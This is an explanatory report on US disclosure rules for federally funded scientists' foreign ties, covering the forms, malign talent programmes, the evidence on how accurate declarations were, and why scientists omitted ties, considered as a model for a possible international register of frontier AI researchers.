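# What US rules on disclosing scientists' foreign ties suggest for an international register of AI researchers

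## What must US-funded scientists declare, and where did the rules come from?

Scientists who do research with US federal money must tell the government about their other posts, grants and contracts, at home and abroad. The duty is old, but since 2018 federal agencies have spelled it out in growing detail, and funders, universities and prosecutors have punished people who left things out.

The US disclosure rules bear on AI because states may one day agree to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, and such an agreement might require them to declare who works on it. A state or laboratory would file a list of those people, called a personnel declaration. It would presumably give each person's name, employer and role, so that the other parties could compare it with what they learned elsewhere. American scientists instead file a form with their own government about their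 own ties, as a condition of a grant, which US rules call "disclosure". The US system is still a useful comparison because it is a large compulsory declaration of scientists' ties with years of enforcement behind it, though anything it suggests about AI is an inference from a different setting.

### Chronology of the rules

The story starts at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research. In June 2016, according to the news report *In FBI's sights* (2019), the FBI asked NIH officials unusual questions about how peer review worked in the US research system and what controls were in place.

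On August 20, 2018, NIH's director, Francis Collins, wrote to the institutions that receive its grants, which the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) numbered at more than 10,000. He raised three concerns: the diversion of intellectual property, peer reviewers who shared confidential grant applications, and researchers who failed to disclose substantial resources from other organisations, including foreign governments (NIH, 2018). Collins cited NIH's existing grants policy and a recent reminder, and added no new duty. He expected institutions to make sure that applications and progress reports listed all sources of research support, financial interests and relevant affiliations (posts or appointments at an institution, paid or unpaid). He also warned that NIH might soon ask them about specific people, and encouraged them to arrange a briefing with the FBI.

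From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and related offences linked to China. Some of its prosecutions of scientists were mainly about undeclared ties.

Two government-wide rules date from January 2021. Congress passed the first in a defence law dated January 1. The provision, now section 6605 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, requires every federal agency that spends more than $100 million a year on outside research to make applicants disclose the amount, type and source of all their current and pending research support. Later that month, in the last week of his first term, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), on the security of government-supported research. He ordered agencies to collect information on employment, outside support, positions and appointments,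 and participation in programmes sponsored by foreign governments. He also told them to standardise their forms and definitions as far as practicable.

The Biden administration kept the memorandum and wrote instructions for carrying it out. In the foreword to the National Science and Technology Council's *Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33)* (January 2022), the White House science adviser, Eric Lander, gave agencies 120 days to develop model application forms. Lander wanted rules clear enough for well-meaning researchers to follow easily, and feared that vague pressure on them would create a "chilling atmosphere". He acknowledged that the guidance dealt with how scientists should disclose their ties and left for later how agencies would use that information in funding decisions.

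The CHIPS and Science Act, best known for its subsidies to chip factories, became law on August 9, 2022. It also barred federally funded scientists from foreign talent programmes of a kind that the Act calls "malign". (A talent programme is a foreign state's scheme that pays scientists abroad to work for its institutions.)

The final common forms are dated November 1, 2023, some 22 months after Lander's 120-day order. COGR, an association of research universities, reports that the White House science office told agencies on February 14, 2024 to adopt the forms unless they had an exception. The National Science Foundation (NSF) added the new certifications about malign programmes for proposals due from May 20, 2024, according to a notice from SIUE (2024), a state university in Illinois. NIH did not adopt the forms until 2026.

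### Who files

The duty to disclose falls on people whom the law calls covered individuals and agencies more often call senior or key personnel. Under NSF's *Definitions* (2023), someone is a covered individual if they contribute "in a substantive, meaningful way" to the project's scientific development or execution and the agency has designated them as one. This includes project leaders (principal investigators), their main collaborators and researchers at federal laboratories, but usually not graduate students.

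NSPM-33 also covers people who help decide which research gets funded. Programme officers, who manage grants inside an agency, must disclose the same information as lead scientists. Peer reviewers and advisory panel members must disclose all of it except their outside research support.

The disclosure rules cover people with influence over federally funded projects, a much smaller group than everyone in a field. A scientist at a company that takes no federal research money does not have to file these disclosures, however important the work.

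### The biographical sketch

An applicant fills in two forms. The first is a structured CV, and agencies use it to judge whether the person is qualified for the project. NSF's *Common Form for the Biographical Sketch* (2023) has these fields:

- **Identity.** Name, current position title, and a persistent identifier, which is a permanent number that separates the scientist from everyone else with the same or a similar name.
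- **Primary organisation.** Its name, city, state or province, and country.
- **Professional preparation.** Degrees, fellowships and postdoctoral training, with places, dates and fields of study.
- **Appointments and positions.** Every titled academic, professional or institutional post, with start and end years, organisation, department and location.
- **Products.** Publications, patents, data sets, software and other work that shows fitness for the project.

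The appointments field is the most important one for foreign ties. It covers full-time, part-time and voluntary posts, "whether or not remuneration is received", and expressly includes adjunct, visiting and honorary ones. Scientists must list posts outside their main employer only if they held them in the three years before the application, so a foreign professorship that ended four years before it is left off the form.

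### Current and pending support

The second form deals with money, time and other resources. It covers what NIH has long called "other support", meaning all resources available to a scientist for research from any domestic or foreign source, whether or not they have a monetary value and whether they go through the university or straight to the scientist. Funders use the form to check whether the scientist has the capacity to do the proposed work, whether someone else is already paying for it, and whether the scientist has a conflict of commitment, which means obligations to a second employer or funder that compete with those owed to the first.

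In NIH's *Current and Pending (Other) Support Common Form*, the scientist gives the same identifying details as in the sketch, then makes a separate entry for each active project and each proposal still under review. Each entry gives the project's title, its status, any award number, the source of the support, the main place where the work happens, the start and end dates, and the total amount in US dollars. It also states how many months a year the scientist will work on the project (including unsalaried months), the project's objectives in up to 1,500 characters, and any overlap with the new proposal in science, budget or time.

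Another part of the form covers in-kind (non-cash) contributions, such as laboratory space, equipment, data or student labour. Scientists list a contribution only if it is worth $5,000 or more and takes up some of their time. Each entry gives the source, the date of receipt, a summary, the dollar value, the months of work, the objectives and any overlap.

Scientists must list consulting on the form if they do research as part of it, or if the work is related to their own research and could affect funding, time commitments or scientific integrity. They must also list any consulting contract, however short, that requires them to conceal ties to the client.

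NIH goes further for foreign posts by requiring the institution to submit copies of the contracts for any foreign appointment or employment that the scientist reports, with English translations where needed. Agency staff can then read the terms themselves instead of relying on the scientist's summary.

Small features of a form can make it hard to answer honestly. Until April 2026, the software that produces NIH's version of the form did not accept zero months of work, so scientists could not accurately report a grant that took none of their time. NIH announced the fix in its *Announcement of Upcoming System Enforcement of Common Forms* (2026).

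By signing either form, the scientist vouches that everything on it is true and up to date, with nothing left out, and declares that they do not belong to a malign talent programme. On the support form, they also certify that they have taken training in research security. A warning beside the signature states that misstatements and omissions may lead to prosecution or civil liability, and cites the federal laws on false statements and false claims. The agencies estimate that each form takes two hours on average.

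### Exemptions and updates

NSF (2024) exempts scientists from declaring support that has ended, conference travel paid for by someone else, teaching commitments, training awards and prizes, ordinary salary from their home university, and honoraria given as a mark of esteem. It also exempts unrestricted gifts, and its broad definition of a gift includes equipment time, samples, research data, lodging and meals, provided that the giver expects nothing in return.

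That proviso is hard to apply. A free flight and a week's lodging from a foreign institute count as a gift if no one expects anything back. If the institute expects some research in exchange, the flight and lodging become support that the scientist may have to declare. The difference depends on an understanding between the scientist and the institute, which an outsider often cannot see.

Scientists file their disclosures with the proposal and must sign them within the 12 months before submission. Under the 2021 law they agree to update the support form whenever the agency asks, before or during the award. NSF collects new support in the regular project reports and has a separate route for reporting ties that scientists had when they applied but left out of the application. Scientists must certify every year of the award that they are not in a malign talent programme. In NSPM-33, Trump also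 told agencies to give people reasonable ways to correct inaccurate or incomplete information.

### Malign talent programmes

A scientist may belong to an ordinary foreign talent programme if they declare it, unless they work for one of the research agencies. Other scientists are banned only from malign programmes, which must meet both parts of the definition in section 19237 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code.

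One half concerns the sponsor, which must be a country of concern (China, North Korea, Russia, Iran, or another that the Secretary of State adds), an entity based in one, or an institution or programme that the government lists under a 2018 defence law.

The other half concerns the bargain. The scientist receives some form of compensation from a foreign country or entity, which may be cash but may also be research funding, free travel, career advancement or an honorific title. In exchange, at least one of these things holds:

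- the scientist transfers intellectual property or other non-public information without authorisation;
- the scientist must recruit others into the programme;
- the scientist takes a foreign job, or sets up a laboratory or company abroad, in breach of the terms of a US grant;
- the scientist cannot leave the contract except in extraordinary circumstances;
- the foreign work limits the scientist's capacity to carry out a US grant, or substantially duplicates it;
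- the scientist must win money from the sponsoring government's funding agencies, with the foreign institution as the recipient;
- the scientist must leave the US institution or funder out of acknowledgements, against the rules of either;
- the scientist must hide the arrangement from the US employer or funder;
- the scientist has a conflict of interest or of commitment that breaks the terms of the US grant.

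Most of these are clauses that someone could look for in the contract. The last is broader, because a part-time post with an otherwise harmless contract can meet it if the hours conflict with what the scientist has promised a US funder.

Congress does not let agencies forbid scientists to give talks, publish, attend international conferences, join open and reciprocal research exchanges or advise foreign students, unless an institution or programme on the government's lists runs the activity (42 U.S.C. § 19232). The required certifications do not apply to awards that scientists applied for before the agency adopted its policy.

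### A worked example

Suppose a chemist, Professor Hale of a US state university, applies to NSF in September 2026. Hale spends two months every summer as a visiting professor in Shanghai, where the host university pays a salary and provides a laboratory and a $150,000 research grant. A doctoral student on a foreign government's scholarship is spending the year in Hale's American laboratory. Two years ago, a university in Milan made Hale an honorary professor, with no pay and no duties.

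Hale must declare the Shanghai post on both forms. The biographical sketch lists it as an appointment, with its title, department, city and start year. On the support form, Hale lists the grant as an active project, with the Shanghai university as the source, $150,000 as the amount and two months a year as the time commitment, and states any overlap with the NSF proposal. The laboratory space counts as an in-kind contribution if it is worth at least $5,000. NSF or Hale's own university could ask to see the contract if the post is part of a foreign government's programme. If Hale had applied to NIH, Hale's own university would have had to send a copy of the contract.

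Whether the post is allowed depends on that contract. The sponsor is an entity in a country of concern, which meets half of the definition of a malign programme. If the contract requires Hale to recruit students for the scheme or keep quiet about it in America, the other half applies too, and Hale cannot truthfully sign. If it only provides for summer research, and the hours and money break no term of a US grant, the post is lawful and Hale only has to declare it.

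The student is easier to overlook because Hale never handles the scholarship money, but it still counts as a resource for Hale's research. Hale lists it in the application's section on facilities and other resources if the student will work on the NSF project, or on the support form if the student works on something else and takes up Hale's time.

The Milan title goes only in the biographical sketch, since no resources come with it. If it had lapsed in 2022, Hale could leave it out. If Milan had also given Hale a small honorarium as a mark of respect, Hale would not have to declare the payment but would still have to declare the unpaid title. A busy person could easily declare the payment and omit the title.

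### The university and the agency

Hale declares, the university submits and NSF decides, and each has a distinct legal position. The university certifies that it has told its scientists about their duties and that they have certified they are in no malign programme, but it does not vouch for everything they declared. Under the 2021 law, an agency can act against the institution only if the institution failed to give the required certification, knew of an omission and did not address it before submitting, or is controlled or substantially influenced by a scientist who knowingly left something out.

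If a scientist knowingly fails to disclose, the agency can reject the application, suspend or end a grant, cut off further funding, bar the person from government money temporarily or permanently, or refer the matter to its inspector general or to law enforcement. It must normally give its reasons and a chance to contest them.

Even if the applicant declares everything truthfully, an agency may turn down an application if the declared support breaks the law or the agency's own terms. NIH's chief research integrity officer told a House subcommittee that only active participation in a malign talent programme automatically disqualifies an applicant for NIH funding (Valdez, 2025, *NIH Testimony on Research Security and Foreign Interference*). Other foreign ties may raise the applicant's risk rating or lead NIH to ask the university for more information.

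### The rules in late 2026

NIH first planned to require the common forms for applications due on or after January 25, 2026, but its system accepted the old formats with a warning through May 7. Since May 8, the system has blocked any submission without compliant forms. For applications due on or after May 25, scientists must also certify their training. NASA's revised forms, which include a similar training statement, took effect on August 5 (NASA, 2026).

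By Valdez's account, allegations to NIH about foreign ties peaked in 2018 and 2019 and fell sharply from 2020. NIH began to require senior scientists to certify their own lists of support only in 2021, and the common forms came later still. Most of the known violations therefore happened under older rules, which varied between agencies and which universities describe as less clear. The American record mainly shows how those rules worked and is much weaker evidence about the present forms. Even under the older rules, though, anyone whose university passed on Collins's letter in August 2018 had notice that foreign support counted.

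In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Research Security*, its review of NIH. GAO found that NIH had met 14 of the 15 federal requirements it examined. NIH is still working with other agencies on the last, which is for certain institutions to certify that they run research security programmes. GAO was less satisfied with the results of the requirements NIH had met. NIH does not ask for all past affiliations, and it requires scientists to report a foreign collaboration as part of a project only when a significant part of the funded work takes place abroad. It must consult certain sources before making an award, but otherwise it generally does not check what scientists declare unless someone makes an allegation.

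## How accurate were the declarations?

Nobody knows what share of American scientists' declarations were wrong. NIH funds projects led by roughly 40,000 scientists and has found serious omissions by 236, but it looked closely only at people already under suspicion. Other official figures cover universities' rules, foreign gifts and small businesses that apply for research money. They give some idea of how common mistakes might be, but none directly measures the accuracy of scientists' declarations.

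### NIH's cases

NIH keeps a running count of allegations, meaning reports that a named scientist may have undisclosed foreign ties. Valdez, Runko and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases*, give the totals to June 12, 2026. Since 2017 NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists, and it judged 273 of them serious enough to raise with the scientist's institution. For these contacted cases, the results were:

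| What NIH found | Scientists | Share of the 273 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed foreign affiliation | 238 | 87.2% |
| Undisclosed grant support | 197 | 72.2% |
| Undisclosed talent award | 140 | 51.3% |
| Undisclosed equity, patent or other significant financial interest | 54 | 19.8% |
| Any serious violation | 236 | 86.4% |
| No violation | 10 | 3.7% |

NIH calls a violation serious if the scientist did not disclose a grant, talent award, equity stake, patent or other financial conflict of interest. An undeclared post does not count as serious on its own. Seriousness depends on what the scientist left out, so a scientist could commit a serious violation by mistake. NIH had not finished 26 of the reviews, so some of these numbers may still rise.

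Many scientists appear in several rows. Ten people had neither an undisclosed affiliation nor a serious violation, so at most 263 had one or the other. The two groups have 238 and 236 members, or 474 in total, so at least 211 people must have been in both. The typical scientist contacted therefore had an undisclosed foreign post as well as undeclared funding, awards or financial interests, rather than just a forgotten honorary title.

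The table does not show which kinds of tie scientists were most likely to omit. Only 54 of the 273 had undisclosed equity, patents or similar interests, perhaps because few had any to declare.

### Why 86% is not the error rate

The 86% covers only these 273 people, whom NIH chose because something already looked wrong, such as a mismatch between a grant application and a published paper, a report from the university or a tip from the FBI. It therefore doesn't measure the share of all declarations that were false.

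The share falls to 33% when the group is widened to all 721 scientists named in allegations, of whom 236 had serious violations. NIH closes most allegations without contacting the institution, according to *Protecting American Innovation*, a July statement to a House committee (Valdez, 2026). The 721 are also a selected group, since someone had to suspect each of them first.

Getting closer to an error rate requires the number of scientists who file. Michael Lauer, then NIH's deputy director for outside research, gave a rough figure in *Examining Federal Science Agency Actions to Secure the U.S. Science and Technology* (Lauer, 2024). He told a House committee that "fewer than 1%" of about 40,000 NIH-funded principal investigators had links to foreign interference concerns. He must have meant the 255 contacted cases, which were 0.6% of the total. By then, more than 600 scientists, or at least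 1.5%, had faced allegations.

On the 2026 figures the answer is again about 0.6% (236 out of 40,000). If NIH judged its cases correctly, 236 is the smallest possible number of scientists with a serious omission, because NIH can count only those it found. The true number is 236 divided by the share that NIH found:

| Share of serious omissions that NIH found | Scientists with a serious omission | Share of 40,000 |
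|---|---|---|
| All of them | 236 | 0.6% |
| One in two | 472 | 1.2% |
| One in five | 1,180 | 3.0% |
| One in ten | 2,360 | 5.9% |

We can't tell from NIH's figures which row is closest to the truth. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the size of a hidden population from the overlap between separate searches, as ecologists do when they tag one catch of fish and count the tagged fish in the next. If the FBI and NIH's own staff had often found the same people independently, that would suggest that few were left to find. But Valdez and colleagues assign each case to one original source and do not report how often two sources identified the same scientist.

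### Problems with the denominator

The figure of 40,000 counts project leaders at one time, but the cases built up over more than eight years. Some scientists stopped leading projects during that period and others started, so the total who led NIH projects must have been more than 40,000. If it was 60,000, for example, the 236 would be 0.4% of them, and the figure in the one-in-five row would fall from 3% to 2%. Some of the 236 may not have led projects, since GAO describes the allegations as involving "personnel on NIH awards", a broader group.

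A larger problem is that many scientists have no foreign ties to declare and correctly leave those parts of the form blank. Counting them makes the system look accurate even if the people with something to declare often leave it out. NIH does not publish the proportion with foreign ties, but suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the 40,000 had a foreign post, grant or award that belonged on the form. Then the 236 would be 6% of the 4,000 people with something to report, compared with 0.6% of all 40,000. If NIH found only one omission in five, the true figure would be 30% of the 4,000.

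For a register of AI researchers, the error rate among people with something to declare is probably more useful than the overall rate. Everyone who belongs on a personnel declaration has something to declare, namely that they work on frontier AI, so there would be no large group of people correctly declaring nothing to lower the rate.

The search was also narrow. China was the country of concern in 243 of the 273 contacted cases, or 89%. That share reflects where investigators were looking and may partly reflect where the undeclared ties were, so the figures are weak evidence of how reliably scientists declared posts in Germany or grants from Japan. NIH's count also excludes undeclared domestic support.

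The figures also don't show whether declarations have become more accurate. NIH first contacted institutions about 158 of the 273 cases in 2018 or 2019, and the yearly number has fallen since. Valdez cites the similar fall in allegations as one sign of "meaningful improvements in institutional compliance". That could be right, as universities and scientists had good reason to take more care after 2018. But the number of cases also depends on how hard people look for omissions. NIH usually checks a declaration in response to an allegation, so fewer allegations would mean fewer discoveries even if scientists were leaving out as much as before.

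### GAO's count of the same cases

GAO's October review gives slightly different totals from NIH's. For 2017 through 2025, GAO counted 697 allegations and 264 cases in which NIH identified disclosure violations. NIH's figure of 721 allegations is higher because it runs to June 2026. The violations are harder to reconcile, because GAO's 264 is larger than NIH's 236 serious violations despite covering a shorter period.

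The most likely explanation is that GAO included minor violations. In an earlier report, from January 2026, GAO divided NIH's cases into serious violations, which could not be mitigated and led to a penalty, violations that were "not serious" and needed only an administrative fix, and cases with no violation. If GAO used the same categories in October, the 264 would be the serious and minor violations combined. That would fit NIH's figures quite well, since at most 263 of its 273 contacted cases can have involved an undisclosed affiliation or a serious violation. The match is not exact, because the two counts end on different dates and NIH still had reviews open.

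Valdez told the committee in July that NIH had identified "possible non-compliance" in 273 matters, which is the number of cases in which NIH contacted an institution. An earlier edition of NIH's summary lists 271 such cases. The figures 273, 264 and 236 all describe roughly the same people, but the first counts suspicions that NIH raised with an institution, the second counts violations of any kind, and the third counts only serious violations.

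"No violation" is the most confusing label because NIH and GAO use it differently. In NIH's summary, it describes ten scientists whose institutions NIH contacted and who were found to have neither an undisclosed foreign affiliation nor a serious violation. In GAO's January report, it means that NIH never contacted the institution. By June 2026, this second group included 448 scientists, or 62% of everyone named in an allegation. NIH reviewed the allegations against these scientists, decided not to take the cases further and never asked the universities what they knew, so the label doesn't show that their declarations were accurate.

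### What universities asked their scientists

A declaration can also be incomplete because the university never asked for the information. The Office of Inspector General at NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), surveyed 773 institutions with NIH grants between October 2020 and January 2021. Its report, *Opportunities Exist To Strengthen NIH Grantees' Oversight* (2022), found that 428 of the 617 that replied (69%) did not require their scientists to disclose every type of foreign interest or support that federal rules covered.

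Some of the gaps were fairly technical. NIH required scientists to tell their institution about a stake of any value in a privately held company. Forty-five percent of institutions did not ask about all such stakes in foreign companies. Most of these asked only about stakes above a certain dollar value, applying the rule for publicly traded shares to private ones as well.

Other gaps involved NIH's main concerns. In July 2019 it had reminded institutions to report foreign talent programmes, foreign professional posts and in-kind support such as laboratory space. More than a year later, 44% of institutions left at least one of the three out of their disclosure requirements, and 96 institutions left out all three. A scientist at one of those 96 could have answered all the institution's questions truthfully without giving NIH the information it wanted. Institutions that did not ask about a type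 of foreign tie mostly did not ask about its domestic equivalent either, which suggests generally weak procedures more than a specific failure to consider foreign governments.

In the inspector general's survey, 15% of responding institutions had identified scientists who failed to disclose foreign financial interests in the previous two years, and 18% had identified scientists who failed to disclose foreign support. Because a university with one omission counts the same as a university with fifty, these figures do not give an error rate for scientists. They also exclude omissions at institutions that did not check for them. About a fifth of institutions relied only on scientists' own disclosures to identify foreign interests or support, and 37% did not record whether support was foreign or domestic.

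The inspector general did not verify the institutions' answers, and the results apply only to the 617 that replied. Three-quarters of the non-compliant institutions were smaller recipients, with less than $10 million in NIH grants, and NIH has since rewritten its forms. But institutions had little reason to invent such failings, so the survey is decent evidence that many declarations under the older rules were based on an incomplete set of questions.

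In a later survey, in early 2024, the inspector general tested whether institutions could tell exempt gifts from research support. The survey included 12 short scenarios about donations, eight describing support and four describing gifts. NIH had approved the correct answers. In one scenario, a donor pledges $1 million a year for five years to an investigator's research on a disease such as Parkinson's and asks in writing for periodic updates. This counts as support because the donor expects something back. One of the gift scenarios describes a $100,000 donation to a division from a person whose disease was cured thanks to its research. The division spends the money on maintenance, salaries and improvements.

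HHS OIG's *Most Institutions That Received NIH Funding Did Not Fully Understand* (2025) found that only 170 of 886 institutions (19%) recognised all eight cases of support, and 220 (25%) recognised none. Experience with NIH money did not seem to help, since only 10% of the 124 institutions that received more than $10 million a year recognised all eight.

A perfect score is a demanding standard. An institution with an 80% chance of getting each scenario right, independently of the others, would get all eight right only 17% of the time. But such an institution would almost never miss all eight, as a quarter of those that replied did. They either called every donation a gift or said they didn't know, which suggests that they did not understand the rule at all. NIH is partly to blame, because its guidance did not explain how explicit a donor's expectation had to be. The survey tested understanding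 of made-up donations, so neither the 19% nor the 86% is an error rate for real declarations. The inspector general invited 2,403 institutions, and the respondents may not be typical.

### Foreign gifts to universities

Universities must declare their own foreign money under a separate law, Section 117 of the Higher Education Act. It covers accredited institutions that receive federal financial assistance and offer a bachelor's degree or a transfer programme of at least two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 117 of the Higher Education Act* (2025), they must report gifts and contracts from a foreign source totalling $250,000 or more in a calendar year.

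Compliance was poor until the government started to investigate. During Trump's first term, the Education Department opened investigations at 19 universities, which by its own account led universities to report $6.5 billion in previously undisclosed foreign funds, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The U.S. Department of Education says American universities reported a total of just over $5.2 billion for 2025, in more than 8,300 transactions. The $6.5 billion presumably built up over several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

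Other sources don't provide a good denominator either. The department's public dashboard showed more than $72 billion in gifts and contracts at 559 institutions as of May 2026, but the trade publication Higher Ed Dive pointed out that it does not give the period the total covers. The department also did not pick the 19 universities at random, so even a precise rate of under-reporting among them would not apply to the rest.

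Section 117 also has little to do with individual scientists. It covers a foreign donor's $300,000 gift for a new library, but not a $50,000 salary that a university in Shanghai pays directly to a visiting professor, because the American university never receives the money. The Section 117 record is relevant mainly because even large organisations with lawyers and accounts departments left billions of dollars off a fairly simple declaration while enforcement was weak. Carelessness or bad faith by individual scientists therefore cannot fully explain incomplete declarations.

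### Small-business proposals

Officials check small businesses that apply for federal research money much more systematically than they check university scientists. A 2022 law requires agencies to assess the security risks of applicants to two programmes, Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer. Applicants fill in a standard form about their foreign affiliations and funding, and officials check the answers with analytical tools or counterintelligence reviews.

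GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (November 2026) reports that five agencies reviewed more than 28,000 proposals in this way in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. They identified more than 1,700 possible foreign risks and over 11,000 other risks, such as those involving patents and cybersecurity. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research* (2026) lists the agencies as the Air Force, the Department of Energy, NIH, NASA and NSF. NIH therefore routinely checks small businesses, though not university scientists.

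That works out at about six possible foreign risks for every 100 proposals. Unusually, officials looked at a whole stream of applications instead of a list of suspects. But they could flag a risk even when the declaration was accurate, so the figure is not an error rate. GAO gives two examples. One is a researcher who is currently a professor in China. The applicant may have declared that post in full, and the agency would still want to know about it. The other is a company that failed to disclose that it maintained a foreign business entity.

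The 1,700 risks include both kinds. If most resemble the professor's, the forms were largely accurate and brought foreign ties to the agency's attention, as intended. If most resemble the company's, up to 6% of proposals left something out, or somewhat fewer if officials flagged several risks in the same proposal. The applicants also differ from NIH's scientists because they are firms, and much of the review concerns their owners, investors and debts.

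### No random sample

Measuring accuracy properly would require drawing declarations at random, investigating each one with the same effort and counting the omissions. None of the figures above comes from such a study, so the error rate is unknown.

GAO reported in January 2026 that the Defense Department and NSF compare research proposals with public and commercial data to verify what scientists have declared. The agencies could in principle publish how many proposals they checked and how many contained an omission, but GAO's report does not include these counts. The inspector general's audits of individual universities have a different purpose. In HHS OIG's *Illinois State University's Management of NIH Awards*, auditors used their judgement to select 698 items of spending, worth about $1.2 million, and tested whether NIH's money could be used for them. They also reviewed the university's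 procedures for monitoring disclosures of outside interests and concluded that it had complied with the requirements. Good procedures make accurate declarations more likely, but the auditors did not check a random sample of declarations for missing ties.

The sample would not have to be very large. If 3% of scientists had a serious omission, a thorough check of 1,000 chosen at random would put the rate between about 2% and 4%, which would rule out both the top and bottom rows of the table for NIH. The check would have to be thorough because even a random sample reveals only the omissions that investigators can detect. They can easily find a foreign post that appears on a published paper, but they may have nothing to compare the declaration with if neither side mentions a private contract.

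## Why did scientists leave ties out, and what led to corrections?

Some scientists left out foreign ties because they misunderstood the rules, and others because they were hiding a second job or a second grant. NIH has not published how many of its cases were of each kind. The difference matters when designing a system of declarations, because a clearer form helps a scientist who is confused but does nothing about one who is concealing a contract. More recently, scientists have had another reason to leave ties out, because US agencies refuse money to people with certain foreign ties. A scientist who declares such a tie can lose a grant or a job.

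### Confusion about the rules

Before the common forms, each agency asked its own questions. GAO's *Federal Research* (2020) compared the five agencies that pay for almost 90% of federally funded research at universities. NSF already asked for even honorary titles, while NIH asked for "relevant positions". An honorary professor in Munich therefore had to list the title for NSF but could reasonably leave it out for NIH. NASA asked about current and pending projects. Parts of the Department of Energy also asked about funding from the previous five years, but only in the same area of technology.

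The agencies' conflict-of-interest policies were no clearer. NIH, NSF and NASA had policies on financial interests, but none defined a non-financial conflict, such as a second professorship that takes up half the year. The Defense and Energy departments had no agency-wide policy. NIH and NSF had written their policies in the mid-1990s, when few people worried about foreign influence on research.

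GAO also interviewed 52 lead scientists at eight universities, whom it chose mainly because they held large grants. At six of the universities, the scientists did not know what foreign talent programmes were or how to identify one. They all agreed that people should disclose membership, but some were unsure whether foreign ties belonged under "other affiliations" on the form. The sample was small and not representative, but these were some of the people best placed to know the rules.

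A few university officials told GAO that membership of a foreign talent programme had been prestigious until a few years earlier, and that researchers openly mentioned it in their publications. This suggests that those researchers were not trying to keep their membership secret, but a scientist might have been open with colleagues in the same field while assuming that nobody at the funding agency would read the paper.

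NIH tried to clarify what counts as "other support" in a notice on July 10, 2019. GAO gives NIH's earlier definition as "all financial resources" available in direct support of a person's research. The notice used a broader definition that includes non-financial help. According to Virginia Tech's *Memo to Faculty Proposing Research Funded by NIH* (2020), the items listed in the notice included laboratory space, materials and staff. NIH said it did not "consider these clarifications to be changes in policy" (NIH (2019)). In a blog post the next day, reprinted in University of California's *NIH and NSF 2019 Grant Disclosure Requirements*, Lauer wrote that the duty was "not new".

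Many of the people who had to comply disagreed. *NIH issues long-awaited guidance on other support, foreign components* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, called the notice and its questions and answers "effectively a significant expansion" of what scientists had to report. COGR also thought they added significant requirements. One answer, which AAMC quoted, counted even unpaid teaching or consulting as other support if it was "in any way related" to the scientist's research or expertise. Taken literally, that would include almost any lecture a scientist gives.

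Nine days after the notice, the university associations raised these problems in a call with Lauer and his deputy. According to COGR's *Update on NIH Other Support Notice and FAQs* (2019), both officials agreed that scientists could read the answers as demanding far more than NIH needed or intended. Michigan State University passed on NIH's advice to err on the side of disclosure when in doubt. That advice is sensible, but it helps only scientists who already have doubts.

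NIH was probably right that scientists had always had to disclose foreign grants, and the universities were probably right that many scientists could not have known that they also had to disclose a borrowed laboratory. Confusion is therefore a good explanation for undisclosed titles, visiting posts and in-kind help. It explains less well the undisclosed grants in most of the cases NIH made contact about, because even the old definition named research grants and covered money from any source. Some of those scientists may have thought they did not have to report a grant held by a foreign university, or may have worked at one of the many institutions that never asked. But someone running a funded project abroad had much less reason to be unsure than someone with an honorary title.

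### Concealment

The most detailed evidence that scientists deliberately hid foreign ties comes from NIH. *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* (Lauer, 2021) describes four scenarios drawn from real cases, written so that no individual could be identified.

In one case, a scientist worked all year for an American medical school and also had a six-month contract with a foreign university. The contract gave him more than $500,000 a year in research funding, along with a laboratory, equipment and trained staff. He told the medical school that he only gave a few lectures there. After NIH funded one of his proposals, he had it translated and submitted it to a foreign agency, which also funded it. Six months later, on a routine NIH form about changes in his other support, he answered that he had nothing to report. He then translated his NIH progress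 report and sent it to the foreign agency as evidence of progress in the foreign laboratory. When the medical school found out, it took action against him as his employer and refunded more than $1 million to NIH.

The other scenarios are similar. One scientist owns most of a $20 million foreign company that sells products derived from his NIH-funded research, and ticks "no" for significant financial interests on his university's annual form. Another has a full-time talent contract that provides $1 million in start-up funds, $250,000 a year for research, a salary of more than $100,000 and a $75,000 housing allowance. He tells his medical school that the award is "just an honor, nothing more", and repeats this after the school finds the signed contract. The last scientist has had five foreign grants in seven years and denies receiving any foreign money. When the school finds the applications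 with his name on them, he says he lent his name to a former student and never read the proposal.

The denials are better evidence of intent than the omissions. A scientist who has misread a form can usually explain the mistake when asked, whereas these scientists gave false answers to direct questions. Some people who made an honest mistake might also lie out of fear, and courts later had to judge intent case by case. Lauer does not say how many of the 214 scientists he counted did this, though he calls the patterns "repetitive".

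Foreign sponsors sometimes required secrecy. NIH officials told GAO that some contracts, including those of talent programmes, expressly prohibited scientists from disclosing the money or their participation to any US funder. A scientist who signed such a contract had to break either it or the American rules. The officials had also seen researchers readily declare money from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, while leaving out money from China. If those scientists had misunderstood what counted as support, they would probably have left out both. But GAO gives no numbers, and a Wellcome grant may look more like an ordinary research grant than payments attached to a part-time post in China.

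*Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*, a Senate subcommittee report from November 2019, examined the Thousand Talents Plan, which China launched in 2008. According to GAO's summary, the plan gave researchers in the United States salaries, research funding and laboratory space as incentives to pass their knowledge and research to China. The subcommittee also described contracts under which scientists set up second laboratories in China to mirror their American work. Scientists with such contracts had an obvious reason to hide them, but these contracts can't explain every omission, since NIH found an undisclosed talent award in only about half of its contacted cases.

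### What declaring now costs

In 2015, a scientist who declared a modest visiting post in China usually faced little more than some paperwork. Since then, Congress and the agencies have made several kinds of foreign tie grounds for refusing funding.

Membership of a malign talent programme is the plainest example, because a member cannot truthfully sign the certification. By February 2026, NSF, NIH and the departments of Defense, Energy and Agriculture all required this certification, according to the Association of American Universities' summary, *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026).

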